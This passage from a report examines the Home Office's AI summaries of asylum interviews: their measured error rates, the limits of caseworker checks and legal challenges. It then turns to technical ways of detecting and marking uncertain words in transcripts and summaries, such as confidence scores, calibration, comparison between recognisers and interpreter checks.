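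In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for missing information alone. The later reviewers could pass such summaries, which would lower their failure rate, but they could also fail an accurate summary for not being useful, which would raise it. Nobody outside the Home Office can tell which effect is larger.

The two reviews also covered different sets of summaries. The pilot's specialists checked every summary produced in two units, which the ministry had chosen because they were available. The later experts checked a sample of summaries from a tool that every asylum caseworker could use. The ministry may also have changed the tool's instructions between the two reviews, but it has refused to publish them.

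Chance also matters. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, 30 failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 20%, and the lower end of that range is close to the pilot's result.

According to Open Rights Group, the experts checked 0.3% of all summaries. That figure assumes about 70,000 cases in four months, which Illingworth derives from an average of 17,515 cases a month. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, but 70,000 looks too high. Tuckett reports that fewer than 50,000 people were awaiting an initial decision in November 2025, so 70,000 summaries in four months would exceed that entire backlog.

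A random sample of 203 summaries would give the overall failure rate to within about six percentage points whether the tool had produced 7,000 summaries or 70,000, so sampling only 0.3% is less of a problem for that estimate than it may seem. But the sample is far too small to compare languages. If one claimant in 20 spoke Tigrinya, it would contain about ten of their interviews. The experts also checked only a small part of the total, whatever it was, so most of the faulty summaries would have gone to caseworkers without a warning.

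Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but Illingworth found that the inbox had received only seven reports in four months. A failure rate of 15% would mean 750 unfit summaries even if the tool had produced just 5,000. Caseworkers must therefore have overlooked most of the problems, thought them unimportant or not bothered to report them.

### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

The Home Office's main defence is that the summary only orients the caseworker. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and cannot use the tool to decide it. As part of its quality checks, the ministry looks at whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. If caseworkers read the full transcript carefully, they have a good chance of noticing errors in the summary.

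In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, an Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London briefing for politicians, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against its source. A caseworker could read both without comparing them. Alsherif and Deen also argue that the summary affects which information the caseworker notices, so a human signature on the final decision is not enough of a safeguard.

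Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript, because the 23 minutes the ministry measured were saved reviewing transcripts. That is too strong, since someone who already knows the outline of a story can read 50 pages faster without skipping any. But a saving of almost a third is large, and the pilot did not test how much of the transcript the caseworkers read or remembered. A simple test would be to put a fact in the transcript but not in the summary, and see whether the decision mentions it.

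Work pressure makes skimming more tempting for caseworkers. In the inspectorate's survey in summer 2025, 84% of 252 caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, while 2% said quality. Some 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Staff turnover was also high, and caseworkers typically left after about 11 months.

In the same survey, about 73% of the caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which one person conducts the interview and decides the claim. This offers some reassurance, because a caseworker who conducted the interview may notice that the summary has left out the threat to the sister. But someone who takes over the file after a colleague resigns has only the documents and the recording.

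It is unclear whether the tool has made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions had fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. The tool has not produced an obvious increase in output, but it did not necessarily cause the slowdown, since staffing and the mix of cases could also have changed.

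### The inspectorate and outside scrutiny

The inspectorate has not evaluated the accuracy of the summaries. It gathered its evidence in 2025 and sent its report to the Home Secretary in March 2026, before the rollout. Only six of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had used the summarising tool. Tuckett described the use of AI in asylum work as "in its infancy" and found that the effectiveness and reliability of approved tools "were varied". These tools include Asylum Policy Search, which searches information about claimants' countries.

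His inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents. The incidents did not involve the official summaries, but they suggest that busy caseworkers may not follow instructions about how to use AI.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, commission an independent audit and ask the inspectorate to investigate. Its claim that the summaries have no quality assurance is overstated, since 203 of them were sampled, but the ministry's compulsory monthly checks do not cover the summaries. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit. Its reason, as quoted by Illingworth, is that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Early deployment seems a good time for an audit, because any fault it found would affect fewer claims.

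The tool is also missing from the public register in which government departments describe the algorithms they use. The Home Office says this is because development began before registration became compulsory, and that it is completing its records retrospectively.

Open Rights Group released a broader study of AI in the immigration system on 27 October 2026. Its *New report* presents the study as evidence of "near total secrecy" and accuses officials of routinely citing national security to refuse requests for information. *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns* (Elton, 2026) covered similar concerns in the *Big Issue* magazine on 17 November.

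### The legal opinion

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned on the Home Office's AI tools. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote the opinion, according to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*.

In Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, the barristers base their argument on caseworkers' duty to consider all the material facts when they decide whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution. An index or search tool would direct caseworkers to the claimant's own statements, but the summarising tool writes new text and may filter out a crucial fact. The claimant cannot object to the summary because the Home Office does not share it. The barristers also criticise the Home Office for not explaining what it counted as an inaccuracy in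 the pilot or what standard a summary had to meet.

They identify several laws that the Home Office may be breaking. Procedural fairness may require it to let claimants respond to material that affects their case. Data protection law gives people rights over inaccurate personal data, which could include a wrong statement in a summary. The Public Sector Equality Duty requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments that show it complies, but Alsherif and Deen note that it has not published them.

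The barristers also measure the tool against the *AI Playbook*, the government's guidance on using AI. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the playbook's principles and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The government published the playbook in February 2025, after the pilot had ended but more than a year before the rollout, so the timing excuses only the pilot, not the later use of the tool. The playbook is not legislation, but the barristers argue it is relevant to how existing law applies.

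The opinion is a reasoned case by specialists, but a campaigning organisation paid for it, and it is not a court judgment. It relies on public information and was written before the rollout. Its strongest argument is probably the one about fairness, because it does not depend on the exact error rate. How well the Home Office can answer that argument depends mainly on how far caseworkers rely on the summary. If they read and weigh the whole transcript, the Home Office can argue that the summary is no different from a colleague's private notes, but if they rely on the summary, claimants have no chance to challenge a document that helps to decide their case.

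Electronic Immigration Network reports that the authors think the findings could help claimants challenge decisions in which caseworkers used AI. A claimant would first have to find out that AI had been used. Anna Turley, the minister who succeeded Norris, wrote in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" about it.

### What a claimant can correct

A claimant can send corrections to the interview record, with help from a lawyer if they have one. They do not get the chance to correct the summary. Each check in the process therefore catches different mistakes:

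| Mistake | Caseworker compares summary with transcript | Claimant reviews the interview record | Second interpreter compares record with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interpreter changed an answer | Not detected | Detected if someone translates the record accurately and the claimant notices | Detected |
| The caseworker left out words while typing | Detected only if the caseworker remembers them | May be detected | Detected |
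| The tool misstated the transcript | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| The tool left out an important fact | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |

In the hypothetical case of the man who left before the police came, his departure wrongly appears after their arrival in both the transcript and the summary. An expert comparing the two would rate the summary as highly consistent, and a caseworker who read the whole transcript would find the same error there. Even if the Home Office reduced the failure rate measured this way to zero, the man's file could still have the events in the wrong order.

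If a mistake in the transcript also appears in the summary, a caseworker who reads both carefully may take the agreement as confirmation, although the summary only repeats the transcript.

The man could discover the mistake if somebody translated the record for him. He would then have to act quickly, since the Home Office has given representatives five working days to send corrections. Even then, the correction might not reach the summary. The Home Office describes the tool's input only as transcript documents, so a summary made before the correction, or from the transcript alone, would still have the wrong order. The caseworker would have to remember that a letter elsewhere in the file overrides the summary.

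A mistake by the tool is harder for the claimant to discover. If the refusal letter repeats a false statement from the summary, a lawyer can point out that it appears nowhere in the transcript. If the summary left out the threat against the woman's sister and the caseworker overlooked it, the letter may not mention it. Her lawyer could show that she described the threat in the interview, but without seeing the summary could not tell whether the caseworker had missed it because of the tool or had read about it and thought it unimportant.

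## Detecting where the source wording is uncertain

Software can find some of the words in a transcript that are likely to be wrong. Speech recognisers can give confidence scores for their output, and a second recogniser or a translation checker can provide further evidence. These methods miss many errors, and a language model that tidies up the transcript can remove the signs of doubt before anyone sees them. If an interpreter makes a fluent mistake and nobody recorded the original words, the transcript may show no sign of it.

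Each method needs different material:

| Signal | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Confidence scores | A recogniser that reports them |
| Competing transcripts from one recogniser | Its lower-ranked candidates, or several runs on the same audio |
| Disagreement between recognisers | The audio and a second recogniser |
| Translation quality estimates | The original words and the translation |
| Comparison with the interpreter | A recording of both the speaker and the interpreter |

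### Word-level confidence scores

A confidence score is a recogniser's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a word is right. Modern recognisers build a transcript from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the recogniser gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The chosen token's probability is its confidence score.

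The software then combines the token scores into one score for each word. Suppose it builds "fifteen" from "fif", scored 0.98, and "teen", scored 0.52. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, average the token scores, which would give 0.75. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *Pisets*, found that using the lowest score worked better than averaging. That would give "fifteen" a score of 0.52, which better reflects the doubt about its ending.

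Software can look for likely errors by flagging every word whose confidence score falls below a chosen threshold. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested this with nine recognisers on 90 English recordings in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. Depending on the recogniser, the software flagged between 36% and 64% of the wrong words, and between 41% and 55% of the flagged words were wrong. In a Whisper transcript with 80 wrong words, for example, it would flag about 90 words, of which 43 would be wrong, and miss the other 37 errors.

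Those results are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after comparing it with the correct text. The best threshold also ranged from an average of 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google, so a score of 0.8 from one product does not mean the same as 0.8 from another. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that scores also vary with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance. A fixed threshold might therefore work differently for a distressed witness and a calm one.

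A word that the recogniser left out has no confidence score. If the recogniser turns "I did not see him" into "I did see him", the four remaining words may all score highly. Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 missing words from their analysis because those words had no scores.

### Calibration

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of the words it scores at 0.8, about 80% should be correct. If only 60% are correct, the scores are overconfident.

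The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the words into groups with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct words in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (words in group ÷ all words) × |share correct − average confidence|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. Here is an invented example with 100 words in two groups:

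| Group | Words | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Low scores | 20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, or 7%. Both groups are overconfident, the low-scoring one more so.

A low ECE does not mean that the scores can be used to find errors. If a recogniser gets 90% of words right and scores every word at 0.90, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't distinguish the wrong words from the right ones.

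A recogniser can also have a low overall ECE but be poorly calibrated for some speakers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 words come from speakers with a standard accent and 200 from speakers with another accent, and the recogniser again scores every word at 0.90. If it gets 95% of the first group's words right and 70% of the second's, it is right 90% of the time overall and its ECE is zero, but its ECE for the second group alone is 20%. An agency that interviews people with many accents should therefore ask for a separate ECE for each accent.

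### How overconfident are the scores?

Jia and Van hamme trained a speech recogniser on audiobooks and tested it on three kinds of English recordings, including dinner parties. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of its word scores, which is the average gap between those scores and the recogniser's actual accuracy. They then added a small program that estimates confidence from the recogniser's scores and rankings. For the dinner parties, they first trained both the recogniser and the program further on similar conversations.

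| Recordings | ECE, recogniser's own scores | ECE, with the added program |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 1.67% | 0.35% |
| Dinner-party conversations | 10.79% | 3.42% |
| Sentences read by volunteers | 23.84% | 18.62% |

The scores were good on audiobooks and much worse on spontaneous talk, with its hesitations and background noise. They were worst on the volunteers' recordings, which differed most from the training data. Training the added program on similar recordings cut the calibration error there from 18.62% to 2.27%. Calibration can therefore improve a great deal, but only if someone has correct transcripts of similar speech to train on.

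The volunteers in that test all had American accents, so it does not show how foreign accents affect calibration. Research on speaker verification, where software checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person, provides some evidence. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a 2026 survey of bias in speech software, cites a study in which unfamiliar accents harmed calibration far more than the software's ability to tell speakers apart. Transcription is a different task, but Kuhn and colleagues note that confidence scores tend to become less reliable as recognisers make more errors. Since recognisers make more errors with many accents and dialects, their confidence scores are probably less reliable for people who speak with them.

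The most worrying errors are wrong words with high confidence scores. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, counted them in transcripts from a medium-sized version of Whisper. Tokens that were wrong but scored at least 0.7 made up 11.1% of all tokens when the noise was much louder than the speech, and 5.0% when the speech was clearly louder than the noise. The researchers had removed obvious cases of invented text, so these were mostly ordinary recognition errors.

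They reduced the first figure to 6.6% with a program that detects and lowers suspiciously high scores. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) instead trained Whisper to give each word in a finished transcript a confidence score based on the recording. Their large version consistently did better than a conventional confidence program, including on eight unfamiliar collections of recordings.

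Confidence scores can also be too low. A recogniser chooses the transcript with the best total score, which may include a token that ranked second at its step. Such a token can't score above 0.5, because the top-ranked token is at least as probable and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Jia and Van hamme found that this makes many correct words look doubtful.

### "Fifteen" or "fifty"

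A recogniser's other candidates can show what the doubtful word might have been. Suppose a man says "They held me for fifteen days", and the recogniser produces two candidates, with these invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| They held me for fifty days | 0.55 |
| They held me for fifteen days | 0.45 |

The software lines up the candidates and, for each word, adds the probabilities of the candidates that contain it. "They", "held", "me", "for" and "days" are in both candidates, so each gets 1.00. "Fifty" gets 0.55 and "fifteen" gets 0.45. Only one word is in doubt, so someone who replays the recording knows what to listen for. An ordinary transcript would contain only "fifty days", and a summary based on it would overstate the length of the man's detention by more than a factor of three.

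A ranked list of candidates like this is called an n-best list, where n is the number of candidates. A word lattice stores candidates as a network that shares the words they agree on and branches where they differ, so it can hold far more alternatives. A lattice with two possible words at each of ten places contains 1,024 transcripts (2¹⁰), while a five-best list contains only five. Those five may differ only in an "um" or a plural, and all leave out "fifteen".

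Older recognisers routinely produced lattices, but Huo and colleagues point out that Whisper and similar systems don't. Users can get alternative wordings by running the recogniser several times with some randomness in its choice of words, as Kumar and Sachdeva (2026) did in *RECOVER*, a system for correcting names.

The recogniser's candidate transcripts may all lack the right word. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, even 20 candidates combined lacked some of the correct words. If the recogniser cannot distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty" in a speaker's accent, every candidate may contain "fifty".

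### Disagreement between recognisers

A second speech recogniser can expose an error to which the first gave a high confidence score. If one outputs "fifty" and the other "fifteen" for the same word, at least one of them is wrong, even if each gave its own output a score of 0.95.

Bondarenko and colleagues' software compares two transcripts by lining up their words and marking each insertion, deletion and replacement. It then regroups related differences, so that "no thing" in one transcript matches "nothing" in the other, and discards trivial ones, such as a name written in Latin letters in one and Cyrillic in the other. An optional last step keeps only the differences where a language model rates the second recogniser's version as better.

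That last step shortens the list but is risky for testimony. If the first recogniser outputs "My father sold wines" and the second correctly outputs "vines", the language model will probably rate "wines" as more likely, and the software will drop the warning.

On seven recordings of Russian lectures, flagging about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, not counting missing words. Comparing recognisers was not reliably better than using Whisper's own confidence scores, although seven recordings are too few to settle the question. The clear advantage of a second recogniser is that it can reveal a word the first one dropped, such as "not", which has no confidence score.

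The method fails when both recognisers make the same mistake, which was also the weakness of Koenecke and colleagues' search for invented text. Recognisers from different companies are more likely to make different mistakes. Kumar and Sachdeva combined five transcripts of company earnings calls by voting on each word, then corrected the names with a language model and a list of expected names. This left 9.6% of the words in names wrong when all five transcripts came from Whisper, and 7.4% when each came from a different company's recogniser. The other four recognisers were on average no better than Whisper at names, so the improvement probably came from the recognisers making different mistakes.

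Combining several speech recognisers' outputs by voting produces a better transcript but can hide where they disagreed. If three recognisers write "fifty" and two write "fifteen", the transcript shows only "fifty", and a reader can't tell that the vote was close. The software needs to store the votes as well as the winning word.

### Correction by language models

Developers also use language models to correct transcripts. In generative error correction, the model receives an n-best list and writes a single transcript. It can take correct words from different candidates or supply a word that none of them contains. If the man later says that his captors released him after two weeks, the whole interview gives a model good evidence for "fifteen".

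Whether correction lowers the word error rate (WER) depends partly on how bad the transcript was. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, gave GPT-4o-mini single transcripts of political speeches and audiobooks. Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro correct transcripts of acted consultations in Nigeria, the UK and the US. Yamashita, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words with Synthetic Data*, used five candidates for each recording, as did Kumar and Sachdeva. These are some of the results:

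| Speech and recogniser | Transcripts given to the model | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speeches, smallest Whisper | One | 44.1% | 21.5% |
| Nigerian consultations, Microsoft Azure | One | 27.4% | 23.9% |
| Company reports in a synthetic voice, Whisper | Five | 16.0% | 14.6% |
| Company earnings calls, Whisper | Five | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Nigerian consultations, Gemini 1.5 Pro | One | 10.2% | 12.9% |
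| Audiobooks, Wav2Vec2 | One | 2.8% | 4.3% |

Correction improved the worst transcripts but harmed the best ones. A language model also changes correct words, and in a transcript with few errors, these new mistakes can outnumber the repairs. The table can't be used to set a safe cut-off, because the models, instructions and recordings all differed.

Correction can also lower a transcript's overall error rate while losing more of its rare words. Yamashita and colleagues tested language models on correcting transcripts of Japanese medical case reports read by a synthetic voice. Given five candidate transcripts, a version of Llama reduced the share of wrong characters from 18.8% to 17.8%, but the share of rare words transcribed correctly fell from 27.6% to 20.8%. GPT-4o-mini raised that share slightly, to 30.5%.

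Rare words are vulnerable to error because the recogniser favours common phrases, and the language model then does the same without access to the audio. Even if the recogniser correctly transcribes "vines", the language model can still change it to "wines". In testimony, the rare word may be the name of a village or a small political party.

When the researchers trained both models on sentences containing the expected rare words, the models got about 85% of those words right. This training requires a list of the words in advance. Kumar and Sachdeva warn that a system relying on such a list never recovers names missing from it, which puts some communities at a disadvantage. An asylum agency could compile place names for each country, but small villages are the most likely to be missing.

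### How correction removes the evidence of doubt

A corrected transcript can be harder to check than the faulty one. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the recogniser wrote that people should be trained "to their hask capacity", and the language model changed "hask" to "task", which was also wrong. "Hask" isn't a word, so a reader would have known to replay the recording, but "task" looks more normal. In another example, the model rewrote "it must remember be one or the other" as "It must be remembered to be one or the other".

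The same thing can happen to "fifteen". If nothing else in the interview indicates how long the man was held, the model has no basis for choosing between the two candidates. It writes "fifty", and the 0.45 probability of "fifteen" is lost along with the list. The summariser then receives a clean sentence with no sign that the number was uncertain.

Fang and colleagues reduced unnecessary changes by having the model first determine whether a sentence contained an error. If it did, the model located the wrong word, considered its pronunciation, listed alternatives and chose one. The software then checked the answer and kept the original if the check failed. With GPT-4o, this method lowered the character error rate on one Chinese collection by 13% to 21%. However, the share of missing characters rose in all four versions of the test, in one case from 0.12% to 0.34%, which is a problem because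 missing characters leave nothing to flag.

Another option is to limit what the model may change. Kumar and Sachdeva's system can only replace a phrase with a similar one from its list of names, and it changed 0.21% of the words in the earnings calls. Without that restriction, the same language model with the same list changed 5.85%, although names made up only 1.75% of the words. The unrestricted version got slightly more names right but also dropped other content.

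*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) describes giving the language model a confidence score for each word to mark the doubtful parts of the transcript. This could make the model less likely to change correct words with high scores, but a rare word often has a low score even when it is correct. It is safer to keep the original transcript, the competing candidates and a record of every change.

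### Correction of accented and dialect speech

Correcting the text alone seems to add little once the recogniser has been trained on accented speech. Mu and colleagues tested speakers with nine English accents, including Indian, Japanese and South African. Unmodified Whisper had an average word error rate of 6.34%, which fell to 3.29% after further training on accented recordings. Using a language model to correct the text from that version's n-best lists lowered it only to 3.22%. Their complete system, which also used pronunciation information, reached 2.07%.

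With both words and pronunciations, the last stage's WER also fell from 2.46% when the language model received one candidate to 2.07% when it received five. Most of these recordings were of people reading sentences aloud, so the gains may differ in an interview.

A model may also treat correct dialect as an error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models and found that they preferred mainstream American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. The preference was strongest for multiple negation, as in "ain't nobody". The study measured which wording the models preferred, not how they corrected transcripts, but a model with this preference could easily change the meaning of a witness's negative statement by rewriting it.

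### Checking translations and interpreters

Even a perfect transcript can be translated badly. Quality estimation software compares a translation with the original sentence, without needing a human translation as a reference, and either scores the whole sentence or marks particular words as possible errors. Developers typically train it on translations that people have rated. If the Spanish transcript says "quince días" (fifteen days) and the translation says "fifty days", the software should flag the error. But one wrong number may barely lower the score of a long sentence, so marks on individual words are more useful for testimony.

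Quality estimation can't find a transcription error if it relies on the faulty transcript. *SpeechQE* gives the example of a misspelled surname. Similarly, if a father says "mi hijo se calló" (my son went quiet) but the transcript reads "mi hijo se cayó", then "My son fell" is a good translation of the transcript even though it isn't what he said.

If a recording includes both the speaker and the interpreter, software can check the interpreter in a similar way. It separates the two voices, transcribes and translates the speaker's words, and pairs each utterance with the interpreter's version. It then looks for details that appear in only one version, such as a date, a name or a "not". In the example of the man who fled before the police came, the machine translation would read "I had already left" and the interpreter's version "and then I left". One of the AI scribes in the planted-error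 experiment may have used both versions when it recovered the mention of a child's wheezing from the Spanish.

A mismatch between the interpreter's version and the speech recogniser's does not show which is wrong. The recogniser may be wrong, especially if the speaker uses a dialect it handles badly. Interpreters also reword speech all the time. If most alterations are harmless, as at the routine clinic in the Pacific Northwest, even software that detected every one would produce mostly false alarms.

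The comparison is therefore better for choosing passages for a human interpreter to check than for correcting the record automatically. Software could pick out the interviews with the most mismatched dates, names and negatives, replacing the random checks that Home Office managers suggested. The software would be least reliable for languages with few transcribed recordings, and qualified interpreters for those languages may also be the hardest to find.

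### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose a man says in Spanish that he was held for fifteen days, the interpreter says "They held me for fifty days", and the microphone records only the interpreter. The recogniser correctly transcribes "fifty" with a confidence score of 0.99. Its other candidates contain the same number, and so does a second recogniser's transcript. A language model finds nothing to correct, and a quality estimator has no Spanish to compare with the English. None of these checks flags the word, because the transcript matches what the interpreter said.

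When an interpreter omits something, the transcript contains no low-confidence word to flag. Better speech recognition can make this problem worse, because readers who see high confidence scores throughout a transcript may trust the interpretation as well.

Sometimes another part of the record conflicts with the transcript. The man may say later that he was home within three weeks, or his lawyer may have a release document. Such a conflict is a reason to ask him again, but it does not show whether the interpreter made a mistake, the man misremembered, or the document is wrong.

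Transcripts typed by a person, including the interview records that the Home Office's summarising tool receives, have no confidence scores or alternative wordings. The Home Office could run a speech recogniser on the audio and compare its output with the typed record, or use a model like the one Aggarwal and colleagues trained, which scores an existing transcript against a recording. Either method could reveal words that the caseworker missed or mistyped. Finding the interpreter's mistakes would also require processing the claimant's own words, which are on the recording only if the microphone picked them up.

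## How a summary can mark uncertain wording

Court transcribers use symbols to mark words they could not hear or were unsure of, and an AI summary could use several of the same symbols. But language models often drop expressions of doubt when they rewrite a text, and readers sometimes ignore or misunderstand the marks that remain. A badly chosen mark can also make the speaker seem unreliable when only the recording was unclear.

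### Marks in court transcripts

Transcribers need an option between guessing a word and leaving a gap. Those who follow the *Guide to symbols that may be used in a transcript* (2022), from the UK transcription company eScribers, write "(?)" after a word they think they heard and "(inaudible)" only if they cannot offer even a doubtful guess.

Recordings in other languages need more marks. The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT), a US professional body, recommends a page with three columns, for the speaker, the original words and the English translation. NAJIT's *General Guidelines and Requirements for Transcription Translation in a Legal Setting* also calls for numbered lines and a key to the symbols. These are some of the marks in use in the UK and the US:

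| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (?) | The transcriber thinks they heard this word but is not certain |
| (inaudible) | The transcriber could not hear the words clearly enough to guess |
| [U/I] | Unintelligible speech |
| [PH] | The transcriber spelled the word by its sound |
| Burro/the donkey | Two possible translations |
| Translator's note | An explanation of context, meaning or culture |
| (in English) | The witness gave this answer without the interpreter |

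In a sample telephone call in Spanish, a man tells his friend to come quickly to "Nolasveel [PH]" and bring "Burro", which NAJIT translates as a nickname. The Wisconsin Court System's *Best Practices for Recorded Evidence in a Non-English Language* (2026) reproduces the call but gives both readings, "Burro/the donkey". The Spanish word is clear, so replaying the call would not show whether the man meant a person or an animal. The [PH] mark means that readers should not rely on the spelling of the place name, and a summary that omits it might report a town that does not exist.

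Transcripts of live testimony carry fewer marks. Under the rules of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, readers must assume that a witness with an interpreter answered in another language unless the transcript marks the answer "(in English)". This avoids repeating "through the interpreter" on every line, but a model that receives only an extract may treat the English as the witness's own words. The rules also describe labeling any passage inaudible as "highly undesirable", which encourages transcribers to try hard but may also encourage them to guess.

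Side-by-side transcripts are not always available. According to *Translated Transcripts From Covert Recordings Used for Evidence in Court*, translators for Australian law enforcement commonly translate foreign speech directly into written English, and the courts receive no transcript in the original language.

### How a suggested reading changes what people hear

Someone who replays an unclear passage while looking at a suggested wording may hear that wording even if it is wrong. Linguists call this priming, and Helen Fraser of the University of Melbourne has studied it in recordings from criminal cases.

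In 1994, a New Zealander, David Bain, made an emergency call to report finding his family murdered. A court convicted him of the murders. Before his retrial in 2009, a police officer digitising the call thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that he had misheard. The retrial jury never heard those four seconds and acquitted Bain.

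Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played an extract of the call to 50 students. On a first listen, without any suggestion, none heard the officer's phrase, "I shot the prick". About a third heard "I can't breathe", and 38% heard no words at all. The researchers then told half the students that "some people think they hear" the officer's phrase, and the other half the same about "I can't breathe". Each group then received the other suggestion.

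About half of the students accepted the officer's phrase once the researchers had suggested it, even if they had just accepted "I can't breathe". Seeing the officer's phrase first also made the more plausible phrase harder to hear. Of the students who had not yet seen the officer's phrase, 84% accepted "I can't breathe", compared with 68% of those who had.

The students only had to agree that the caller "might have said" the words, but most of those who agreed were also confident. *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (2011), by Fraser, Stevenson and Marks, describes an earlier experiment with 190 people in which the false phrase influenced opinions about Bain's guilt. Many listeners kept hearing the phrase after seeing evidence against it.

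Fraser (2017), in *Assisting listeners to hear words that aren't there*, describes a detective's inaccurate transcript that primed listeners, especially if they knew or assumed something about the case. A caseworker who replays an asylum interview usually knows the file already. Cleaning up the sound may not help, because *'Enhancing' forensic audio* reports that it can make a recording seem clearer without making the words easier to identify. It can also make a misleading transcript more convincing.

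A summary that offers "fifteen/fifty" could therefore influence the person who checks the recording, though perhaps less than in Bain's call, which may contain no words in those four seconds. Fraser and Kinoshita's students all listened first, and many still changed their minds, so the checker should write down what they hear before they see the candidates. This at least shows whether the suggestion changed their answer.

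### Five ways to mark a summary

Suppose a woman tells an asylum interviewer, through an interpreter, how long she was in detention, and the recording of the interpreter's English is unclear. A summary could deal with this in several ways:

| Method | Example | What the reader learns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Through the interpreter, she said that she spent fifty days in detention. | The English wording is the interpreter's | Does not show which word is in doubt |
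| Quotation with a reference | She spent "fifty days" in detention (14:32). | The exact words and where to check them | Quotation marks make the words look certain |
| Bracketed alternatives | She spent [fifteen/fifty] days in detention. | Both candidates | Both may be wrong |
| List of doubtful passages | To check: length of detention, 14:32. | What to resolve before deciding | The reader may not get as far as the list |
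| Declining to state the detail | She said how long she was in detention, but the recording is unclear (14:32). | She answered the question | Leaves out two useful candidates |

Attribution is the only one of these methods that suits a whole interview. It can go at the top of the summary, followed by a note on whether anyone has checked the interpreter's English against the original. Without that note, readers could assume that unmarked sentences have been verified.

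Bracketed alternatives work best when there are two clear candidates. If the recogniser has produced five different village names, it is more honest to give none. Quotation is useful where the choice of word matters, as with the Russian woman in Finland who preferred "gay" to "lesbian". But the quoted word would be the interpreter's, and the summary should make that clear.

### Doubt about the words and doubt about the speaker

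"She claims to have spent fifty days in detention" and "she allegedly spent fifty days in detention" both suggest disbelief, when the problem is that the number is hard to hear. A note giving the cause of the doubt can avoid this, for example "recording unclear", "interpreters disagree" or "she said she was not sure". These causes should be kept separate, because only the last describes the speaker's own uncertainty.

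A general label such as "uncertain" or "low confidence" does not show whether the speaker was unsure or the recording was unclear. If a summary reads "detention: fifty days (uncertain)", a caseworker may conclude that the woman could not remember. A refusal letter could then cite her vagueness about dates when the actual problem was a faulty microphone.

Some labels in court transcripts carry the same risk. eScribers' transcribers write "(sic)" when they know that the speaker made an error, but in interpreted testimony the error may be the interpreter's. *Transcriber Tips*, from AAERT, an American association of court transcribers, distinguishes "inaudible", for what nobody can hear, from "unintelligible", which it compares to gibberish. A reader might blame a poor recording for "inaudible" passages and the speaker for "unintelligible" ones.

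NAJIT's rule for gestures would also suit these marks. Its transcribers may write "raises hand" but not "raises hand to ask question", because the purpose is an interpretation. For the same reason, "four-second pause" is safer than "hesitates". The marks should also cover the interviewer's words, since interpreters alter questions as well as answers. Marking only the applicant's statements would make the applicant look like the source of all the doubt.

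### How doubt disappears in rewriting

A summariser has to shorten the text, and a marker of doubt such as "I think" or "(?)" is easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without it. The summariser can also remove doubt by merging two sentences or replacing a cautious verb with a firmer one.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. They gave five language models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports to rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewrite with the original, without knowing which was which, and judged which expressed its main finding with more certainty. The measure is simple:

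Certainty distortion = rewrites that changed the level of certainty ÷ all rewrites

| Model | Scientific sentences, paraphrased | Scientific sentences, rewritten as news | Radiology sentences, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% |
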